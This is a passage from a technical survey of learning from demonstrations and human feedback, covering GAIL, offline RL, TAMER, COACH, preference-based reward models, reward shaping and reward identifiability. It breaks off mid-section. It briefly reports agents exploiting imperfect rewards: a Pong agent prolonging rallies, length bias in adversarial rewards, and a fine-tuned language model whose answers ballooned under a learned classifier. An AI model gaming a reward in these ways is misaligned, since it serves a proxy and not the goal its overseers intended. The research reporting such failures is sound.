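DAgger needs an expert to label the states the learner visits, so it cannot be used when only recordings of the expert remain. Inverse reinforcement learning offers another way to learn how to recover from mistakes, because a learner that practises with an inferred reward loses reward when it drifts from the demonstrated behaviour. But the older methods had to solve a planning or reinforcement learning problem every time the reward changed. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) worked out what policy this process leads to, so that they could train towards it directly.

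They started from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning and allowed the reward to be any function of state and action. The resulting policy then has the same occupancy measure as the expert:

ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) × Σ γᵗ P(sₜ = s)

A policy's occupancy measure, ρ(s, a), is the discounted number of times it visits state s and takes action a there. Expected return is the sum of ρ(s, a)R(s, a) over all pairs, so two policies with the same occupancy measure earn the same return under every reward function. Matching occupancy measures amounts to Abbeel and Ng's feature matching with a separate feature for every state-action pair.

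Exact matching is impractical, because a few demonstrations leave most pairs unvisited and the learner would have to avoid them all. Ho and Ermon therefore match approximately, using a second neural network called the discriminator. It estimates D(s, a), the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record what it does.
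2. Train the discriminator to tell these pairs from the expert's.
3. Use −ln D(s, a) as the reward and improve the policy with one step of TRPO, which limits how far the policy moves.

With equal amounts of data, the best possible discriminator is D = ρ_learner / (ρ_learner + ρ_expert). If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the learner, D is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. If the learner visits it three times as often, D is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. The policy therefore shifts towards pairs it visits too rarely. Once the two match, every pair has a reward of 0.69 and the reward no longer favours any action, so an engineer could not use the final discriminator to give another robot the expert's goal.

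The method needs interaction because the learner's occupancy measure depends on how the environment responds to the learner's actions, and the recordings only show how it responded to the expert's.

Ho and Ermon tested the method on simulated control tasks, using experts they had trained with TRPO on the true reward. Each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

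| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | Adversarial imitation | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Hopper | 25 | 3,384 | 3,561 | 3,571 |
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
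| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

Adversarial imitation matched the expert on the hopper task with four demonstrations, while cloning needed 25 to come close. More demonstrations did not always help cloning, which scored 5,947 on a two-legged walking task with 11 demonstrations but only 1,599 with 25. Cloning did better on Reacher, where an arm moves its tip to a target, possibly because such a short movement leaves little time for errors to compound.

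Learning from fewer demonstrations required a lot of practice. For the hopper, the learner used four demonstrations, containing about 200 state-action pairs, but it also took 25 million steps in the simulator, while cloning took none. Ho and Ermon note that TRPO needed a comparable number of steps to train the experts from the true reward. Replacing demonstrations with practice makes sense in a fast simulator, but not on a robot that breaks when it falls.

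Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents for *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* and found that some of this success may not come from imitation. The reward −ln D is always positive, so an agent collects more of it by making the episode last longer. In the hopper, ant and humanoid tasks, the episode ends when the figure falls over, so staying upright increases the total reward whether or not the movement resembles the expert's. When Orsini and colleagues corrected for episode length, −ln D lost its large advantage over other reward formulas on these tasks. The bias can't explain the half-cheetah result, because those episodes all have the same length.

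They also found that the best settings differed between demonstrations by trained programs and demonstrations by people. Ho and Ermon used only demonstrations by trained programs, so their scores are weak evidence about learning from people.

### Recordings that include rewards

Sometimes recordings come with rewards, such as a mark for each successful attempt, but the learner can neither practise nor consult the expert. *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares cloning with offline reinforcement learning in this situation. The paper's main algorithm, conservative Q-learning, estimates Q-values from the recordings and keeps the estimates low for actions the recordings don't support. Otherwise, it would favour actions whose value it had overestimated for lack of data.

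With perfect demonstrations and no further assumptions, neither cloning nor reinforcement learning has an advantage, because both have to guess in states missing from the recordings. Reinforcement learning can do better when the task has few critical states, where only a few of the available actions are good. For example, a robot can cross a wide room in many ways, but it has to line up with the doorway. Cloning is trained to reproduce the expert's exact path across the room, while an algorithm that uses rewards can learn that many paths are good enough. This advantage disappears on a cliff edge, where every step is critical. Kumar and colleagues proved the result only for a simplified case in which the recordings cover every action in every state.

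Imperfect data can also help. If an expert sometimes wanders off course, the recordings contain recoveries, and reinforcement learning can use the rewards to tell which ones worked. DAgger gets similar information by asking the expert, but cloning copies the wandering too. Kumar and colleagues proved that, if noisy recordings cover the important states well enough, the worst-case loss of offline reinforcement learning grows with the square root of the task's length. For cloning from the same amount of perfect data, it grows in proportion to the length. Making a task 100 times longer therefore multiplies the bound by 10 for offline reinforcement learning and by 100 for cloning.

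They tested this with a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for completing the whole task. The table gives success rates with equal amounts of data.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data, untuned | Offline RL, expert data, tuned | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 22.8% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 20.0% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
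| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 12.3% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The noisy data made a bigger difference than the choice of algorithm, but tuning also mattered a great deal. Untuned offline reinforcement learning had a lower average than cloning in nine of the 11 comparisons on expert data, which included mazes and a robotic hand. Tuning with only the recordings reversed most of these results, though cloning still did better at opening a door from human demonstrations (86.3% against 79.1%).

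All of these tests used the task's own measure of success as the reward. The results are a good reason to use such a reward when the data include one, but they don't show that a reward inferred from demonstrations would work as well.

### Inferred rewards for language models

For language models, the usual form of cloning is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. Practice is easier than in robotics because a language model can generate its own answers without a simulator. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, July 2026) introduces PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations), an adversarial method that uses these generated answers.

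PARED reduces each answer to eight numbers: its length, the share of the text on each of five topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. A logistic classifier uses these numbers, their squares and the products of each pair to estimate the probability that an answer is a demonstration. The reward is the logarithm of that probability. The classifier has only 44 weights and a constant, so a person can see from them which features raise the reward. PARED then trains the policy by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and regularly refits the classifier to the policy's latest answers.

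In the main experiment, the team trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to answer adults and children differently. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1, not people. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each trained policy with the original model on 400 new prompts per audience. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained policy won, excluding ties.

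| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | not tested | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising the two scores | not tested | 73.8% |

With 4,000 demonstrations, copying them worked better than using the inferred reward alone, but doing both worked best. The second stage used the same demonstrations, so fine-tuning had evidently left some of their information unused. The lead over DPO is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap. There was also only one judge, which may favor the style of the demonstrations.

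Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, which suggests that the demonstrations provided something the scores did not. But with a second model, Gemma 3 4B, maximising the scores worked better than PARED. When both methods started from the fine-tuned version, maximising the scores won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%.

The choice of the eight numbers mattered a lot. The first classifier favoured longer answers. When Wiliński and colleagues stopped refitting it, the fine-tuned Qwen model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, and its win rate was only 58.1%. Refitting kept answers near 650 tokens. Removing length from the list instead of refitting worked almost as well, with a win rate of 83.7%. With refitting and without length, PARED won 84.6% of comparisons whether or not the model had first copied the demonstrations.

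## 2008 to 2017: learning a reward from ratings and comparisons

Cloning, DAgger and inverse reinforcement learning all need demonstrations from someone who can do the task, and sometimes no one can. Knox and Stone (2009) point out in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a robot may have too many moving parts for a simple set of controls, and that flying even a simulated helicopter takes an expert. Many more people can judge the result than produce it, as with master-level chess, so researchers turned to learning from judgements.

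### A trainer who watches and reacts

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", introduced a method in which a person watches a program act and sends signals of approval or disapproval. The program fits a model, H(s, a), of the signal the trainer would give for taking action a in state s, and takes the action with the highest predicted signal. When a signal arrives, the program corrects the model by a fraction of the prediction error. It leaves the model unchanged when the trainer sends no signal, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

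The program doesn't add up future signals because, Knox and Stone reason, the trainer has already considered the consequences. In Tetris, a badly placed piece may not cause problems until several moves later, but a trainer who sees the gap it leaves can disapprove at once. The trainer therefore does the credit assignment, which leaves the program with a supervised learning problem.

Treating the same signals as ordinary reward can teach the wrong behaviour. Suppose a trainer teaches a robot to walk to a door three steps away by giving +1 for each step towards it and −0.5 for each step back. With γ = 0.99, walking straight to the door earns a return of 2.97 and ends the lesson, while stepping forwards and backwards forever earns about 25. A reinforcement learner that maximised return would therefore never reach the door, even though each of the trainer's signals was sensible. TAMER compares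 +1 with −0.5 at each step and chooses to step forwards, so it reaches the door.

In fast tasks, it is harder to tell which action a person is rating, because people take time to react. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock back and forth to gain enough speed to climb a hill, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds. Knox and Stone spread the credit for each signal evenly over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

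Nine people trained Tetris programs by judging their play, and the programs cleared an average of 66 lines in their third game. Most of the trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the program would not get any better. Programs that learned from the game's own score improved much more slowly at first but ended up much better. One cleared more than 586,000 lines per game, but only after 3,000 games. Human judgements are therefore a poor substitute for a true score when one exists and the program can easily play many games.

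### Feedback that depends on the learner

TAMER's model gives each action in each state a single value, but Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the learner improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people rate the same action differently depending on how the learner behaved before. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing the green ones. For two rounds, some people saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green, others a passable dog that took a detour, and others a good dog that took the shortest permitted route. In the third round every dog took the detour, and people rated its first step from −50 to 50.

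| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the same first step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Passable | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise a step in a dog that had been bad and criticise the same step in the others. This feedback looks more like an advantage, which depends on the current policy, than a fixed reward. For example, if three actions have Q-values of 1, 2 and 3, the middle action has an advantage of about +1 when the learner nearly always takes the worst action, and about −1 once it nearly always takes the best. A trainer can therefore reasonably praise the middle action at first and discourage it later.

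MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". An ordinary actor-critic method estimates advantages from rewards and uses them to adjust the policy. COACH uses the trainer's signal f instead:

change in θ = α × f × ∇ ln π(a | s)

Here θ is the policy's parameters and α is the step size. A positive signal makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If f equals the advantage on average, these updates follow the gradient of expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. Trainers can also praise a good action less and less as the learner adopts it, because its advantage shrinks to zero and giving no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

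A TAMER agent can unlearn a behavior if its trainer praises it less over time. MacGlashan and colleagues showed this with a small wheeled robot that was supposed to stay still whenever it saw a ball. They first rewarded it for staying with a rapid burst of signals that added up to a large value. Later they gave it a single reward for staying, and it drove off. The single reward was lower than the model had predicted, so it reduced the predicted reward for staying below that for moving forward. In COACH, by contrast, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

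The same robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned three, and failed at the two that built on earlier lessons. The trainer was one of the authors and deliberately used fading praise, so the comparison doesn't show how either method would do with ordinary users. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is an advantage, which limits its guarantee. They also proved that a modified version converges.

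Both methods need a person to watch while the program learns. That is manageable for two minutes of robot training, but not for a video game that takes thousands of hours of practice.

### From comparisons to a reward

Comparisons avoid the drifting scale of ratings. To turn people's answers into a reward function, researchers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It is the two-option case of Jeon and colleagues' choice rule, with β = 1, and gives the probability that a person prefers A to B as

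P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The probability of preferring the option with the higher reward depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% at a gap of 0, about 73% at 1, about 88% at 2 and about 98% at 4. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from the same private Gumbel shocks that Rust used to model the bus manager.

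The model is quite restrictive. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, the model predicts that they prefer A to C 88% of the time, because the differences in reward add up. It also cannot represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To fit the rewards, choose the ones that make the observed answers most likely. The likelihood is the product of the model's probabilities for all the answers people gave. Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives a loss to minimise:

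loss = −Σ ln P(chosen over rejected)

If the reward model scores A above B by 1, it gives A a 0.73 probability of being chosen. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person chooses A, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the person chooses B. The loss is steeper when the model gave a lower probability to the person's choice. A choice of A pushes the gap wider with a slope of 0.27, and a choice of B pushes it narrower with a slope of 0.73. If people choose A in seven comparisons out of ten, these pushes balance when the model's probability is also 70%, at a gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85. If all ten choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows and no finite gap is best, so engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the rewards from growing too large.

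### Choosing what to ask

An answer to a two-way comparison carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of questions matters. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) kept a probability distribution over possible reward functions and looked for the question whose answer would rule out the most. Suppose eight candidate rewards are equally likely and people answer without error. If the candidates split four to four on a question, either answer eliminates half of them, so three such questions are enough to identify the right one. A seven-to-one split will probably eliminate only one candidate.

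Their algorithm designed the two trajectories for each question, subject to the physics of the vehicle, instead of picking them from recorded behaviour. In simulated driving, it learned the right reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions actively or did not design the trajectories.

People make mistakes, so "rule out the most" is a risky rule. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that a robot that only tries to reduce its uncertainty may ask questions that people find very hard. At the extreme, it could show two nearly identical trajectories. The person would have to guess, so the answer would be unpredictable but teach the robot nothing. The paper instead chooses questions by information gain, the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. If half the candidate rewards give A a 95% chance of being chosen and the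 other half give B a 95% chance, the gain is 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. If every candidate gives A a 50% chance, the gain is 1 − 1 = 0.

### Atari games and a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) combined comparisons with neural networks and large-scale reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had applied the same basic method to much simpler problems. Riad Akrour and colleagues, for example, assumed a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, and asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long, which they could judge in three to five seconds.

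Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy practises, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the reward model's current predictions.
2. The system picks pairs of clips from this practice and shows them to a person, who chooses one, calls a tie or says that the clips can't be compared.
3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to the answers so far.

The reward model scores each moment of a clip, and the clip's score is the sum of those scores. This assumes that people judge a clip by its total reward, whereas later regret-based models assume that they judge how far it falls short of the best possible behaviour. The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, with a tie counting as half a vote for each clip. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted preference at 95%, however large the gap between the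 two clips' scores, which limits how much one careless answer can distort the fit.

In most experiments, the reward model was the average of three networks, each trained on its own random resample of the comparisons. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and requested comparisons for those on which the networks' predictions differed most. Christiano and colleagues call this selection method a crude approximation, and on some tasks it worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

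"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) hid the true reward from the agent. It blacked out the score on the Atari screens and kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because episode length would have revealed part of the goal. It measured performance with the true reward, and compared human answers with synthetic ones that always favoured the clip with more true reward.

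On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning with the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, training with the learned reward worked slightly better than training with the true one, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. In the ant task, human comparisons worked better than synthetic ones. The instructions had asked people to prefer an upright ant, and this preference turned out to help training.

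The seven Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agent matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, but remained behind on Breakout and Space Invaders. Agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons per game usually did as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic ones, or slightly worse. On Qbert, the agent trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from at first, but people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human comparisons comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

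The most striking results came from tasks with no true reward to compare against. The simulated hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to do backflips and land upright from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The authors gave the feedback themselves and judged the results by eye.

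The backflip suits reinforcement learning because the method needed no recording to copy, and no one had to work out which muscle-like forces produce a backflip. A person only had to say which of two clumsy attempts looked more like one. The reward model scored the rest of the practice, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, comparable to the $25 cost of computing.

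They also changed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. On the robot tasks, predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting numerical scores, while on Atari neither was consistently better. With one-frame clips, the method needed many more comparisons to get the same results.

In the most important test, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. An untrained player constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so the early clips presumably gave the reward model plenty of evidence that missing is bad but little about winning. The agent then maximised a reward that captured only part of the goal. New comparisons could have shown people these rallies once the agent's play had changed, which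 is why the researchers concluded that feedback should continue during training.

Continued feedback can still fail if the agent never does anything worth comparing. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) notes that random exploration may produce clips so alike that comparing them gives the agent little information. The paper starts with a policy that imitates demonstrations, then uses comparisons to improve on it.

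### Goals in words

A reward model for backflips doesn't help teach a different trick. If the model could judge whether any described goal had been met, the person would only need to write a new description.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, trained a reward model for a small grid world with instructions like "put a red circle above a blue square". They adapted Ho and Ermon's adversarial method. A classifier takes an instruction and a picture of the grid, and learns to distinguish examples of the finished goal from states the agent has reached. The agent gets a reward of 1 whenever the classifier gives a probability above 50% that the goal is finished.

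This creates a problem as the agent improves, because more of the states labelled as failures are really successes. Bahdanau and colleagues therefore discarded the 75% of the agent's states that the classifier rated highest and used only the rest as examples of failure. The agent then carried out 99.5% of instructions correctly, close to the 99.9% achieved by the best agent trained on a hand-programmed reward.

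They also tested Russell's idea that a reward carries over to new situations better than a policy does. When they made red squares impossible to move, the agent's success rate on instructions about red squares fell from 98% to 52%. Training the agent further with the same classifier, unchanged, raised it to 69%. The classifier still described the goal correctly, even though the agent's old way of reaching it no longer worked.

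This classifier needed more than 100,000 example goals for its best results. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) needed none, because it used CLIP, a model that had already learned to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a sentence and an image into two lists of numbers, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is higher when the image fits the sentence better. Given one sentence per task, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling", a simulated humanoid learned five of eight poses with a 100% success rate. It never managed to stand with its arms crossed, perhaps because CLIP can't tell that pose from ordinary standing. It learned to kneel with the largest of four CLIP models, but never succeeded with the other three.

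Larger models have not removed the problem. *RoboReward* (2026) compared 22 vision-language models as judges of real robot recordings, and a relatively small model trained for this task beat much larger general ones. Robots trained by reinforcement learning also performed better when the judge was more accurate. The paper calls reward modelling a key bottleneck for reinforcement learning in the real world.

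*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in October 2026 on 35 two-armed robot tasks. It checked whether a model's score rises as the task advances, and whether it falls when a video runs backwards or when the robot tries and fails to fix a mistake. The table shows the four best models that had no examples of the tasks. Higher is better, and scores can be negative.

| Model | Understanding the task | Tracking progress | Failure and recovery | Consistency |
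|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora (specialised for robots) | 71.9 | 81.4 | 15.6 | 52.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 51.3 | 90.0 | 12.8 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 57.8 | 69.2 | 4.8 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.5 | 66.9 | −2.2 | 38.4 |

General-purpose models are now among the best judges, but they track a task's progress far more accurately when it is going well than after it has gone wrong. This weakness matters more for reinforcement learning than for choosing which finished recordings to copy, because a robot that learns by trial and error makes mistakes constantly. A judge whose score rises during a failed attempt to correct a mistake would reward the robot for that attempt.

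## 1999 onwards: what feedback cannot reveal about a reward

The robot judges in *RoboValue* made mistakes that better models may avoid. But even unlimited, accurate feedback can leave several reward functions that fit it equally well, as the all-zero reward did in Ng and Russell's work. Which one a learner picks matters only if they lead to different actions.

### Extra rewards that cancel out

Engineers often add extra rewards to guide a learner, which is called shaping. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

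Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for the change in potential at each step:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that R and R′ have exactly the same optimal policies. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives a short proof. Add up the discounted extra rewards along a trajectory of T steps:

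(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The intermediate terms cancel, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the episode ends in a state with zero potential, and it shrinks to zero if the episode goes on forever with discounting and bounded potentials. The agent cannot affect the second term because it does not choose where it starts. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, and no policy can gain from shaping by going in circles.

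Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. Apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number, any other change to the reward can alter the best policy without further assumptions about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a 1975 result similar to the main theorem.

This is useful to engineers. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title, describes how the three authors sped up learning in a grid world with a potential based on the estimated distance to the goal. But it is a problem for anyone trying to infer a reward, because adding a shaping term based on any potential to the correct reward gives another reward that explains the expert's choices just as well.

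### When the difference matters

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot has three states: in the lobby, on the upper floor, and job over. In the lobby it can leave its parcel at the front desk, which ends the job, or take the lift. On the upper floor it can only deliver the parcel, which also ends the job. The table shows the true reward and an alternative that adds a potential of 10 on the upper floor and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting.

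| Action | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Lobby: leave the parcel at the front desk | 3 | 3 |
| Lobby: take the lift | 0 | 10 |
| Upper floor: deliver the parcel | 5 | −5 |

Under both rewards, the front desk is worth 3 in total and the lift is worth 5, so the robot should take the lift. An expert who followed the softmax rule would take it 88% of the time under either reward. The ambiguity is harmless as long as the building stays the same.

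Now suppose the lift breaks, so that taking it strands the parcel and ends the job. Taking the lift is worth 0 under the true reward, so the robot should use the front desk. Under the alternative, it is worth 10, so the robot takes the broken lift and keeps a bonus that would otherwise have been subtracted upstairs.

The shaping theorem holds for any transition probabilities, including those of a broken lift. In the theorem, the robot earns the 10 by arriving on the upper floor, which it never does if the lift is broken. The table instead gives the 10 for the action of taking the lift. As long as the lift always works, behaviour cannot show which of these rewards is right.

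Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, when rewards may depend on the next state, demonstrations from one environment are compatible with any expected reward for actions whose outcomes differ in another. A learned reward can therefore carry over to new situations, as Russell expected, only if there is information besides the demonstrations to identify the right one.

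### What demonstrations and comparisons leave open

Skalse and colleagues also worked out what different kinds of feedback can reveal about a reward when the feedback is unlimited and people behave exactly as the learner assumes.

| Feedback | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Perfect demonstrations | Everything except which actions are best |
| Demonstrations by a softmax expert | The potential, and how an action's average reward is divided among its possible outcomes |
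| Noisy comparisons of clips of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | The potential, if it is equal in all starting states, and rewards for steps no episode can reach |
| Error-free comparisons of clips | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

An expert's mistakes can reveal how much more one option is worth than another. A perfect expert who always takes the lift shows only that the lift is worth more than the front desk. If a softmax expert takes it 88% of the time, the learner can work out that the lift is worth 2 more. Comparisons under the Bradley-Terry model reveal the size of the difference in the same way. But this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and real people's mistakes don't follow a formula that closely.

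Short clips reveal more than whole episodes because they end before the extra rewards cancel. In the lobby example, a clip of the robot taking the lift earns 0 under the true reward and 10 under the alternative. If people judged clips only by the reward collected in them, they would prefer the front-desk clip, worth 3, about 95% of the time under the true reward and almost never under the alternative.

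Skalse and colleagues conclude that most of these ambiguities do no harm when the goal is to find the best policy in an unchanged environment. The exception is the ambiguity left by error-free comparisons, which show which outcomes are better but not by how much. Deciding whether a gamble is worth taking requires knowing both.

### Assumptions that restore a unique reward

Economists faced the same problem with choice data. Kang restates their result for an agent who follows the softmax rule. If the transition probabilities and the discount factor are known, two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if

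r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)]

for some potential Φ. Counting the unknowns shows why. The lobby example has three rewards to find, but the expert's behaviour supplies only one number, the share of trips by lift. The two missing numbers correspond to the two states where the robot acts.

Economists usually solve this by assuming the value of one action's reward in each state. Kang's example is the bus study, where the payoff from replacing an engine is set in the model rather than inferred from the manager's choices. In the lobby example, suppose the analyst already knows that the front desk is worth 3 and the upstairs delivery 5. The expert's 88% means that the lift is worth 2 more than the front desk, or 5 in total. Subtracting the 5 for the delivery leaves the correct reward of 0 for taking the lift.

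Kang calls this assumption a normalisation, because it does not restrict which behaviour the model can explain. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". If the analyst had wrongly assumed −5 for the delivery, the calculation would have given 10 for the lift. Those values would have fitted the data perfectly but given the wrong prediction for a broken lift. Kang's description is fair for explaining existing behaviour, but Rawat and Rust's warning matters more to anyone who wants to use the reward in a new setting.

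Watching the expert in a second environment is safer. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that an expert's behavior in two environments with sufficiently different transitions determines the reward up to a constant. In the lobby example, an expert with the true reward would take the broken lift only about 5% of the time, so taking it is worth 3 less than the front desk. Taking the working lift, which led to a delivery, was worth 2 more than the front desk. The delivery must therefore be worth 5, which the analyst no longer has to assume.

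Another approach is to learn the potential from the data. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, does this by giving the discriminator separate parts for the reward and the potential. Kang shows that this recovers the reward under four conditions: the reward depends only on the state, actions have no random outcomes, the data cover a sufficiently connected set of states, and training reaches an exact optimum. The ambiguity remains if any of these conditions fails.

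### Goals and mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how the expert turns a goal into actions. A traveller who keeps leaving home late and missing flights may not much mind missing them, or may want to catch them but always underestimate how long the journey takes. A helpful assistant would do nothing in the first case and set an earlier alarm in the second.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. They point out that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Observing the person in more environments does not necessarily help, because the planner could be irrational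 in a different way in each.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. At least three absurd explanations of the traveller do very well by this measure:

- The traveller wants nothing and would follow the same routine whatever the reward.
- The traveller wants to perform exactly the actions observed, and chooses perfectly.
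- The traveller wants to avoid exactly those actions, and always chooses the worst option.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour. A sensible explanation would also have to specify how strong each of the traveller's biases is and when it applies, and these details make the program longer. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay, and which seems to affect them more for chocolate than for wine. Any sensible explanation also has an almost equally simple opposite, in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner reverses it back before acting.

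The proof that the absurd explanations are among the simplest assumes a reasonable choice of programming language. That the sensible explanation is much more complex is a conjecture, and the arguments for it are the variety of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. But the sign reversal does not depend on that conjecture, and it is enough to show that a learner cannot use simplicity to decide whether to help people or thwart them.

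People nevertheless judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, with enough data, will suffice for machines too. They cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. An assistant that expected people to underestimate travel times could interpret the missed flights correctly without a complete theory of human irrationality.

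A second kind of feedback can also help, such as the traveller saying, "I wanted to catch that flight." Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources always reduces the ambiguity if each can settle something the other cannot. The assistant would still have to assume that the traveller means it, since someone who enjoyed missing flights and always lied about it would say and do the same things. But assuming that people usually answer honestly is a much weaker assumption than assuming that they plan perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a strong argument against learning goals from behaviour with no assumptions about people, but it becomes a weak one once the learner makes a few plausible assumptions. The practical danger is that a wrong assumption can make the learner confident in the wrong answer.

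### Good decisions and good luck

Comparisons also require an assumption about how people answer. Christiano and colleagues' assumption was that people judge a clip by its total reward, or partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggest that people judge the quality of the decisions instead. They measure this by regret:

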